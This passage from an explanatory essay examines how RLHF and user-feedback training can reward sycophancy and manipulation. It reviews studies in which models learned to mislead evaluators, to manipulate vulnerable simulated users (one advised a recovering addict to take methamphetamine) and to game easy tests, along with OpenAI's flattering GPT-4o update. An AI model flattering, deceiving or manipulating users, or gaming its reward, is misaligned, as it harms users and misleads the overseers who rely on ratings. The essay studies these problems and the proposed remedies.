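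Later work weakened this conclusion. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of the result may be due to bugs. Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, explains that the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, so in most cases the AI couldn't have known the right answer. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the AI's argument, but none of the story. The AI could therefore improve its score mainly by sounding convincing.

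Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both programs the full story, switched to a newer AI that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. This time accuracy rose along with the reward. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower than with the full story, but training no longer raised the reward while lowering accuracy. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, and the newer AI or the reasoning step must have mattered too.

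Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long texts is common practice, and that they withheld the story from the reward model because real evaluators don't have time to check it. This is true of many evaluators, but the original paper mentioned neither choice and presented the training as standard. The critics did not repeat the evaluation with people, and they examined the programming task only briefly.

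The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the original paper's title. If an AI can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, RLHF can teach the AI to argue well for wrong answers. The experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

### What changes when users rate their own conversations?

Paid evaluators often judge answers to questions they never asked, whereas a user who clicks a thumbs-up is usually judging an answer to their own question, which may be about their own behaviour. When it is, flattery can influence the rating directly. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute this danger, and one of them, Micah Carroll, had already studied it.

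In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained AI systems on feedback from simulated users. The systems reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get better feedback. In one widely reported example, a simulated user was recovering from addiction, and the AI advised taking a little methamphetamine to get through the week.

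The AI also learned to identify and manipulate vulnerable users, even when they were only 2% of all users, while behaving properly with everyone else. Someone checking 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no vulnerable users. An average satisfaction score wouldn't reveal the manipulation either, because the manipulated users gave good feedback.

Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real people, and the researchers chose settings in which training would reward manipulation. So the experiment shows that training on user feedback can produce manipulative systems, but it doesn't measure how often companies' systems manipulate users.

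On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. In its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said that the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had made several changes at once, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update did well on the company's usual tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

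Users probably did like the new model, as the trial indicated. But the trial was a poor safeguard because it measured roughly what the new reward signal had encouraged, so flattery could raise both the reward and the trial results. OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed compared with the other changes, and the company was explaining its own mistake. But its explanation fits the experiments, and it had little reason to invent a fault in its own training.

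### How much do chatbots side with the user?

Withdrawing one update did not solve the problem. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found a lot of flattery in 11 AI models, including a version of GPT-4o from before the update. They looked at how often each model endorsed something a user had done or planned to do, using three collections of text:

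- 3,027 requests for personal advice, with replies from popular Reddit comments or professional advice columnists;
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of which the forum had judged to be in the wrong;
- 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The models sided with the user in 51% of the Reddit disputes, and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions when they clearly took a side.

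The article's best-known figure is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The results behind it are in percentage points, although the wording suggests a relative increase. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. A relative increase of 48%, the article's figure for these requests, would put the models at about 58%. But the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues gives an average of 87%, with individual models ranging from 77% to 94%. That average is 48 percentage points above the human rate and more than twice as high. In the Reddit disputes, the human rate was zero because the researchers had chosen only posts that the forum condemned, so a relative increase can't be calculated. The article doesn't explain how it arrived at 49, but the number lies between the 48-point gap for advice requests and the 51-point gap for Reddit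 disputes.

Most replies didn't clearly endorse or reject the user's action, and these rates leave them out. The preprint's counts allow a comparison that includes all the replies to requests for advice.

| Who replied | Endorsed, among replies that took a clear side | Clearly endorsed, among all replies | Clearly rejected, among all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39% | 12% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 39% | 4% |
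| GPT-4o | 91% | 19% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 79% | 18% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 11% | 3% |

Some models approved of users' actions much more readily than people did, but Mistral-7B did not. All 11 models rarely objected. People clearly rejected the user's action in 19% of replies, while no model did so in more than about 7%. The flattery therefore consisted partly of leaving out criticism, which a user would find hard to notice.

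The human replies are an imperfect standard, because Reddit users may vote for blunt comments for entertainment, and a friend might have been gentler. But Cheng and colleagues report similar results for the Reddit disputes using paid crowdworkers' judgements instead. The tests also date from March to August 2025, and developers have since replaced many of these models.

### What does flattery do to the person who receives it?

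Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either sided with them or agreed with the forum, and then wrote to the other person in the dispute. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

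The table shows how the people who received flattery differed from the others, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

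Willingness to repair meant participants agreeing that they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change their own behaviour. Similarly, 75% of letters by people who had read a critical reply included an apology or admission of fault, compared with 50% of letters by people who had read a flattering one.

People rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, and in the live chats they also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Whether the tone was friendly or neutral made no difference to how far the replies changed people's view of the conflict. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made no difference to this either, although they trusted the reply less. In the preprint's analysis, people described the flattering chatbot as objective about as often as the critical one (7% and 8% of written comments).

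The researchers had instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified, whatever the user had done. The experiment therefore compares flattery with condemnation, and can't show how much of the difference came from one chatbot making people more sure of themselves and how much from the other making them less sure. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, explaining that people often took "neutral" replies as mild approval.

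This matters most for the live chats. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, such as going to an ex-partner's art show without telling one's current partner. Some participants had probably done nothing wrong, and for them the critical chatbot gave the misleading answer. In the imagined conflicts, by contrast, outsiders had judged the person to be at fault. The researchers also measured people's intentions straight afterwards, so nobody knows whether the flattered participants apologised less in the following weeks.

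Even so, the flattering chatbot was fairly realistic. When the researchers had ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 continue the same conversations, the models endorsed users' actions at rates much closer to the flattering chatbot's than to the critical one's.

The flattered participants may well have felt better, and that is an improvement if they only wanted to feel justified. But people usually ask for advice to find out whether they have missed something, and they can't learn that from praise they would have received even if they had behaved worse. Such praise would also fail the test of responsiveness, because it doesn't depend on what they did.

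Flattery about a quarrel also affects someone who isn't in the conversation. When a doctor wrongly reassures a patient, most of the harm usually falls on the patient, but when a chatbot tells a man that he owes his sister no apology, some of the harm falls on his sister, who doesn't get to rate the answer. Even a perfect measure of the user's wellbeing would not include the harm to her.

### How firm are the preferences that the ratings record?

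RLHF assumes that a rater's choice expresses a preference the rater had before being asked. Schwarz and Strack doubted that people's reports of life satisfaction express judgments they already held, and there is more reason to doubt that a rater already had a preference between two unfamiliar paragraphs about Venus.

Wu tested how well people know their own choices. Fifty people recruited online through Prolific read pairs of AI answers, picked the better one in each pair and then explained why. In four of each person's trials, Wu swapped the answers, so that the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

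Psychologists call this choice blindness. One participant had chosen an accurate answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. In some other cases, the participant's explanation fitted the original choice, which suggests that they partly remembered it.

The 91% figure doesn't measure how many ratings are wrong, because participants had made a real choice before the swap and ordinary rating systems don't swap answers. Some participants may also have noticed the swap but not wanted to object during a paid task. The result still suggests that many choices were weakly held, and that a person's explanation of a choice is poor evidence of why they made it.

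Wu then trained reward models on data in which a known share of the recorded choices had been reversed, to test the effect of errors. With 10% reversed, the smaller of two models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, which a developer could easily overlook. But reversing about 16% halved the average gap between that model's scores for preferred and rejected answers. For the larger model, this took reversing about 33%. Errors did more damage when they affected close comparisons, where people's preferences are probably weakest.

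With half the choices reversed at random, the data contained no information about what people preferred. The reward model still scored answers, partly by length. When Wu used such a model to pick the best of up to 64 answers, a reward model trained on the original choices scored the picks no higher than random ones. The first model's own scores still rose steadily as the number of answers increased, so a developer relying on them would have seen progress that hadn't happened.

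Raters' standards can also change between ratings. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six ideas from an AI and one written by a person. The human idea was the same in both rounds, though participants didn't know in advance that it would be. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10.

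Between the rounds, the team used the first ratings to tune the system that selected the AI's ideas. The tuned system seemed to select better ideas, but the gain disappeared once the researchers allowed for more generous ratings in the second round. The change in generosity was small enough to be chance, so this isn't strong evidence that researchers' standards drift in one direction. But it shows how people comparing ratings over time can mistake a change in the raters for an improvement in the AI. Repeating one unchanged item is an easy way to check, and the hospitals could do this by asking patients to rate the same description of a visit each year.

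### Can an AI change people's minds without changing its ratings?

Flattery raises the score without improving the advice, but an AI can also influence people without changing the score. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people ranked three anonymous pharmaceutical companies as investments, talked to an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then ranked the companies again. The evidence supported several rankings, so no single ranking was correct.

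The AI matched its way of speaking to some participants' personalities, but this had no reliable effect on their rankings. It also fitted its arguments to some participants' values and background, while keeping the recommendation and the evidence the same. This raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's recommendation.

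The participants who heard the fitted arguments knew that the AI had influenced them more. But none of seven ratings changed detectably, including the quality of its answers, how correct and trustworthy it seemed, and whether they would use it again. A study of this size could have missed small changes. If the result holds, a company can't use satisfaction scores to tell whether its AI is steering people, because the people it steers may be just as satisfied as everyone else.

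This influence isn't necessarily harmful. A good teacher also picks examples that suit the student, and the participants chose between companies that were about equally good. The influence would matter more if the AI recommended whichever fund paid its owner a commission.

RLHF wouldn't directly reward this kind of steering, since it didn't improve the ratings. But it wouldn't discourage it either.

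### Do people benefit from talking to chatbots?

The best evidence of benefit comes from chatbots designed for a particular purpose. In 2025, Heinz and colleagues published a trial of Therabot, an AI chatbot for people with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 adults to use it for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptom scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. The advantage was still present at eight weeks, when the falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points.

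A difference of that size would matter to someone with depression, but a waiting list is a weak comparison. Participants knew whether they were receiving help and reported their own symptoms, the same problem as in trials of open-label placebos. The trial also can't separate the effect of Therabot's advice from the effect of having something to talk to every day.

An earlier trial used a slightly stronger comparison. In 2017, Fitzpatrick and colleagues gave 70 students either Woebot, a chatbot with scripted conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy, or an e-book about depression. After two weeks, depression had fallen more in the Woebot group, but anxiety had fallen in both groups. The trial was too short to show whether the benefit lasted.

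Neither result shows that training on users' ratings helps people. Woebot followed scripts, and Therabot's developers trained it on conversations mental health experts had helped write. Both could challenge a user's distorted beliefs because people had designed them to. A chatbot trained to win approval might learn to do the same if users valued it, but it might also learn to agree with users because agreement gets higher ratings.

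Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which AI conversations tailored to each person's beliefs reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted two months. The comparison group talked to the AI about something unrelated, so having a pleasant conversation can't explain the difference. The AI changed people's minds by giving them counter-evidence, which is close to the opposite of flattery.

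Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, are harder to judge. De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to one reduced people's feelings of loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. That is a real gain if the goal is to reduce loneliness. But their longest experiment ran for only a week, and people who regularly feel less lonely after using a chatbot may have less reason to call a friend.

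In a four-week study of 981 people by Fang and colleagues (2025), those who chose to use ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But lonely people may use chatbots more in the first place, and the study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion AI, separates what researchers have observed, such as emotional reliance among some heavy users, from risks they infer from companies' incentives.

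In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a randomised trial of everyday advice from GPT-4o with 2,302 people in the UK. Participants talked to the model for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group had a casual conversation with it. Of those who had asked for advice, 75% later said they had followed it. But two to three weeks after the conversation, their wellbeing was no better than the comparison group's.

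The result means that a company can't treat users' willingness to follow its AI's advice as proof that the advice is good for them. It isn't a reason for alarm, though. The advice was rarely unsafe, one conversation may be too little to change how someone's life is going, and advice can be worth having even if it doesn't make a person happier within a month.

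## Can AI training reward honest reassurance without rewarding flattery?

A developer can choose when to ask users for a rating, and the timing can change which replies training rewards. In this invented example, Maya shows a chatbot her plan to leave her job and open a café, with a budget that leaves out staff wages. The table shows how she would rate three possible replies out of 10, both straight away and a month later, after an accountant has gone through the budget.

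| Reply | Rating now | Rating after a month | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt correction: the budget leaves out wages | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Flattery: the plan is excellent | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Correction with honest encouragement: the budget leaves out wages, but the menu and location are good | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |

Training on the immediate ratings would favour flattery, while training on the average of the immediate and later ratings would favour the correction with encouragement. Training on the later ratings alone would also rule out flattery, but it couldn't distinguish the correction with encouragement from the one without. Maya would rather hear about the wages from someone who also notices what she got right, and only her immediate rating reflects that preference.

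But if the flattery makes Maya so confident that she never shows the budget to an accountant, she has no reason to change her mind, and her rating after a month is still 9. Flattery then scores higher immediately, after a month and on average, so waiting for the later rating doesn't help.

In practice, only some flattered users would find out. If a share p do, the later rating for flattery averages 4p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 5p, and the average of both ratings is 9 − 2.5p. The encouraging correction averages 7.5, so it scores higher only if more than 60% of flattered users find out. If the developer used only the later rating, the threshold would fall to 20%, but training would no longer reward kindness over bluntness.

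### Can people rate advice after seeing how it turns out?

People who rate advice straight away have to guess what will happen if they follow it, and the AI can influence their guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge the conversation. A simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, such as buying a television, and another AI model simulates the result. The developer can keep the conversation out of the simulator's instructions, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome just by describing it attractively.

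The researchers tested this on chatbots that advised people about shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, users needed a product with a particular feature but had to ask the chatbot which products had it. The researchers scored each decision as 0 if the user bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the feature. If the product had the feature, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the user paid, so the best score was 1.

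The researchers trained the chatbots with simulated raters, then had 200 people try the shopping task. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with simulated hindsight.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
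| Average score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |

Participants' immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, even though one chatbot was much worse. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the other correctly said that none of the options had it. Honesty lowered satisfaction only slightly in this experiment. But the participants were shopping for imaginary products, and nobody was frightened or grieving, so the experiment can't show whether the method preserves honest comfort.

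One advantage of simulation over waiting is that it can show a rater a problem the user would never have discovered. A simulator could show Maya's café running out of money to pay its staff, even if the real Maya would have blamed the weather. This works only if the simulation reveals the relevant fact. In the experiment with people, those who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that wrongly talked someone out of a suitable television could still get a good rating. Training on such ratings could make an AI too discouraging, because people who give up on a good plan rarely find out that it would have worked.

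The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. On the researchers' simulated shopping tests, one chatbot's average decision score was −0.71 with immediate feedback and 0.18 with hindsight simulated by a larger model. When the chatbot's own smaller model simulated the outcomes, the score was 0.12. However, simulating whether a television has 8K resolution is much easier than simulating whether a business will survive. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages may need more elaborate simulations.

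Ratings given in hindsight may also undervalue comfort that matters only briefly. A nervous flyer may be very grateful for a chat during take-off and barely remember it a month later. Training that used only the later rating would miss most of the benefit, so a developer who wants to reward honest comfort needs ratings from both times.

After OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a statement quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company was changing how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This helps when users discover that the chatbot misled them, but some never will. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, people exposed to flattery trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, so training on long-term satisfaction could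 reward flattery too.

### What if the developer checks the ratings?

A developer can also compare ratings with the accuracy of the answers, with what people go on to do, or with the opinions of independent assessors. In the shopping experiment, the researchers compared ratings with people's decisions and found that people who gave the chatbot trained with hindsight higher immediate ratings also tended to make better decisions. They found no significant link for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, so its ratings did not show whether it had helped.

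Training would stop rewarding kindness if a developer used such a check as the only score. An accountant scoring the replies to Maya only on accuracy would rate the two corrections equally. The developer could instead reject any reply that fails the check and use Maya's ratings to choose among the rest. That would exclude the flattering reply, and the encouraging correction would win with an immediate rating of 7 to the other's 6, even if Maya never discovered her mistake.

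This works for missing wages because an accountant can say what belongs in a budget. It works less well when sensible assessors might disagree, for example about whether Maya would be happier running a café. Assessors can also make mistakes, as the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments often did. Since assessors don't feel the comfort themselves, they may dismiss encouragement as padding. It would be better to ask them whether a reply is true and leaves out nothing important, and to ask the user whether it was kind.

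If the developer checks behaviour instead, a returned television is good evidence that the advice was bad. Whether people follow advice is weaker evidence of its quality, as the UK AI Security Institute's trial of GPT-4o showed.

Any check used in the training reward becomes another indicator that the AI can learn to satisfy without improving. This happened when Wen and colleagues rewarded an AI for passing easy programming tests, so developers need to keep some checks out of training.

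### Would removing the incentive to influence users also stop an AI from teaching?

Another approach is to stop rewarding an AI for changing what users think. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world delicate if designers can't easily specify how it should be and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs.

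Ordinary training rewards an action for everything it causes. A path-specific objective leaves out the effects that pass through the delicate part. To score an action, the designer calculates the reward it would have earned if the delicate part had developed as it would have after a default action.

The researchers illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent barges them into a river to get past. If the person's position is delicate, the designer scores every action as though the person were still on the path, so barging gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, because the objective removes only the incentive to put them there.

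In a simulation of a recommender system, users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. An ordinary recommender encouraged users to develop predictable tastes, which made them easier to please. With path-specific objectives, users' tastes changed more slowly and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. But even random recommendations changed tastes somewhat, so Farquhar and colleagues warn that the method is safe only if the delicate part (here, users' tastes) is stable enough that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm.

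To apply the method to Maya, let a be the chatbot's reply and Z her opinion of her plan. Her rating R depends on both. Ordinary training looks for the reply with the highest

R(a, Z(a))

where Z(a) is the opinion that the reply produces. A path-specific objective looks for the highest

R(a, Z(d))

where Z(d) is the opinion she would have had after a default reply d, such as a neutral summary of her plan. Flattery gets a 9 mainly because it raises Maya's opinion of the plan, so it would lose most of its advantage.

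But the correction also helps Maya by changing her opinion. If the reply affected R only through her beliefs, every reply would earn the same score. Farquhar and colleagues don't discuss teaching, but their definitions imply that treating a pupil's beliefs as delicate would remove the incentive to teach. A tutoring system rewarded for test scores would get the score the pupil would have achieved after a default lesson, whatever lesson it actually gave. Honest reassurance has the same problem, because it helps a frightened patient by changing what the patient believes and feels.

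A designer could get around this by treating fewer things as delicate. They might protect Maya's values, such as how much she cares about independence, while rewarding changes in her beliefs about the budget. The AI could then also earn a reward for giving her false beliefs, unless the designer checked their accuracy. Alternatively, an assessor could score the reply itself for being true, clear and considerate. That reward doesn't depend on Maya's beliefs, so the AI would have a reason to explain the problem well, and she would learn as a side effect, but the AI would have no reason to find out whether she had understood.

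The method is also hard to apply outside simulations. The designer needs a causal model of the user and an estimate of what the user would have thought after a reply they never received. Experiments alone generally can't provide that estimate once the effects extend beyond a single step. The researchers say that deciding what counts as delicate is also an ethical decision.

### Which preferences should an AI satisfy if it can change them?

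Maya's flattery depends on a false belief, but an AI can also change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse later requests for unhealthy food. If training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant may learn that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice keeps eating unhealthy food and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified. Asking her again after a month wouldn't reveal a problem, because by then she would approve.

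Their formal model extends the Markov decision process, a standard description of how an agent's actions change its surroundings and earn rewards. They add the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let the AI's actions change that state. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same action can be good by a person's present preferences and bad by their later ones. The designer has to decide which evaluation counts.

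For example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want them if he came to believe in them. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI that adds up his evaluations as he makes them has an incentive to convert him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. The names below are theirs, slightly simplified.

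| Objective | What the AI tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at each moment | Can reward converting Bob |
| Final reward | The preferences the person ends up with | Ignores the objections of earlier selves, so almost any influence can pay |
| Initial reward | The preferences the person started with | Can lock those preferences in, or make the later self miserable |
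| Natural shifts reward | The preferences the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences further, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Present preferences, provided they develop as they would have without the AI | May permit little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Only the person's evaluation of the next step | Makes the AI less capable, and can still reward immediate influence |
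| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which preferences are correct, and the AI may still lead the person away from them |
| Unambiguous desirability | A result at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have | May permit only inaction |

They suggest that RLHF resembles the final-reward objective because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Flattery and hidden information can then raise the reward. RLHF can also be short-sighted, and looking further ahead only partly solves the problem. A recommender that considers only the next click will choose clickbait. One that looks further ahead can learn that clickbait loses users' trust, but it also has time to increase its reward by slowly changing their preferences. Delayed ratings involve the same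 trade-off, since a month gives Maya time to discover the flaw but also gives the chatbot time to win her over.

The last objective, which combines unambiguous desirability with a rule for choosing the best permitted policy, is the most protective, but it could also prevent honest help. The woman with depression who sees no point in therapy might object to a chatbot that tried to change her mind, and her objection would count as much as her gratitude after recovering. If the chatbot followed her initial preferences instead, it might encourage the unhealthy thoughts she currently endorses.

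The eight examples of failure are simple and invented, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer already knows people's preferences and how they change, and even then none of the objectives works well in every case. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people often manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

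Later experiments by Williams and Carroll, also from 2024, supported their concern by showing that training on simulated users' feedback could produce manipulation. The hindsight method that Liang and colleagues published the following year addresses part of the concern, false expectations about outcomes. But it assumes that the user's underlying preferences stay the same, so it can help someone who bought the wrong television more easily than it can help Alice.

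### Do the ratings express preferences at all?

These remedies all assume that people have preferences to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings used in RLHF express no stable preference. Some are non-attitudes, given by people who have no opinion but have to answer. Others are preferences that people construct on the spot, much as Schwarz and Strack thought people judge their life satisfaction. A rater might also misread the task, or have a real preference that isn't fully settled.

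They propose four checks:

- ask the same question again later;
- ask it in different words that mean the same thing;
- change the order of the options;
- compare answers to different questions about the same value.

For example, a developer could ask some raters which of two replies to Maya is better and ask others which is worse. Asking the same rater both questions on different days would show whether their choice depended on the wording.

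The researchers applied versions of the checks to two existing datasets. In one, a person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the other, where people rated how harmful various requests were, one person gave 100 to a request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Among pairs the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

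These inconsistencies didn't cancel out. The more consistent raters judged requests to be about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the less consistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. That doesn't show the consistent raters were right, since someone who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting the ratings would produce better reward models.

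The checks add little work, because a developer needs to repeat only a small share of the questions. But they can't detect flattery that people reliably enjoy, since Maya might prefer praise every time, however the developer words the question. They also don't reveal when raters consistently use a word in different senses, as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting.

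Discarding ratings that change when a question is repeated could remove some useful evidence about reassurance. A person may reasonably want comfort on the evening after a failed exam and criticism a week before the resit. If a developer treats that change as noise, the AI loses a chance to learn when comfort is appropriate. Repeated questions should therefore describe the same situation as well as show the same reply.

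### What do OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do?

Developers also write down how their models should behave, rather than relying only on ratings. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values the company wants its model Claude to have.

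| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | The model should push back politely and not just agree | Claude should be "diplomatically honest", and shouldn't give deliberately vague answers to placate people |
| Comfort | The model may empathise with a user's view, but shouldn't change its own view just to agree | Claude may choose what to emphasise and say it kindly, but shouldn't tell even white lies |
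| Reliance | The model should support people's relationships with others and not encourage emotional dependence | Claude shouldn't encourage excessive reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest |

Both documents would favour the correction with encouragement for Maya. The constitution's rule against vagueness is especially relevant because the models Cheng and colleagues tested flattered people partly by leaving out criticism. Its rule against white lies also excludes some comfort. An AI following it couldn't tell the trapped driver that colleagues were looking after her dead husband, but it could stay with her and tell her truthfully that the crew was working to free her.

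A written rule against flattery doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI asked for a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise" in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update two months later. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

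Anthropic used an automatic classifier to measure how often Claude is sycophantic when people ask for personal guidance. The classifier scored whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It flagged sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

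Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the classifier may have made mistakes. Conversations about relationships would be especially hard to judge, because neither Claude nor the classifier has the other person's account. Still, Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, and the overall figure alone would have hidden how much worse it was in some kinds of conversation. OpenAI has also developed tests of whether its models follow the Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*).

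Personal information about a user can make a model more sycophantic. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with and without user profiles and records of earlier conversations. Some questions came from Reddit users who were clearly at fault in a dispute, and others called for a neutral answer. Personal information worsened the models' sycophancy by an average of 61.7% on the researchers' measures. Those measures relied partly on another AI judging how far a reply had moved towards the user's preferences, so they may have counted some helpful tailoring as sycophancy.

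This concern applies to OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o episode, which included more personalisation so that users could control how ChatGPT behaves. Personalisation could reduce flattery by letting Maya ask for blunt criticism, but it could also increase flattery by giving the chatbot a record of how badly she wants the café.

Tests of sycophancy also need to include people who deserve reassurance. A model that criticised every plan would never flatter Maya, but it would discourage someone whose budget was sound. A test could catch both mistakes by pairing Maya's budget with one that includes the wages, and checking that the model corrects the first and reassures the owner of the second.
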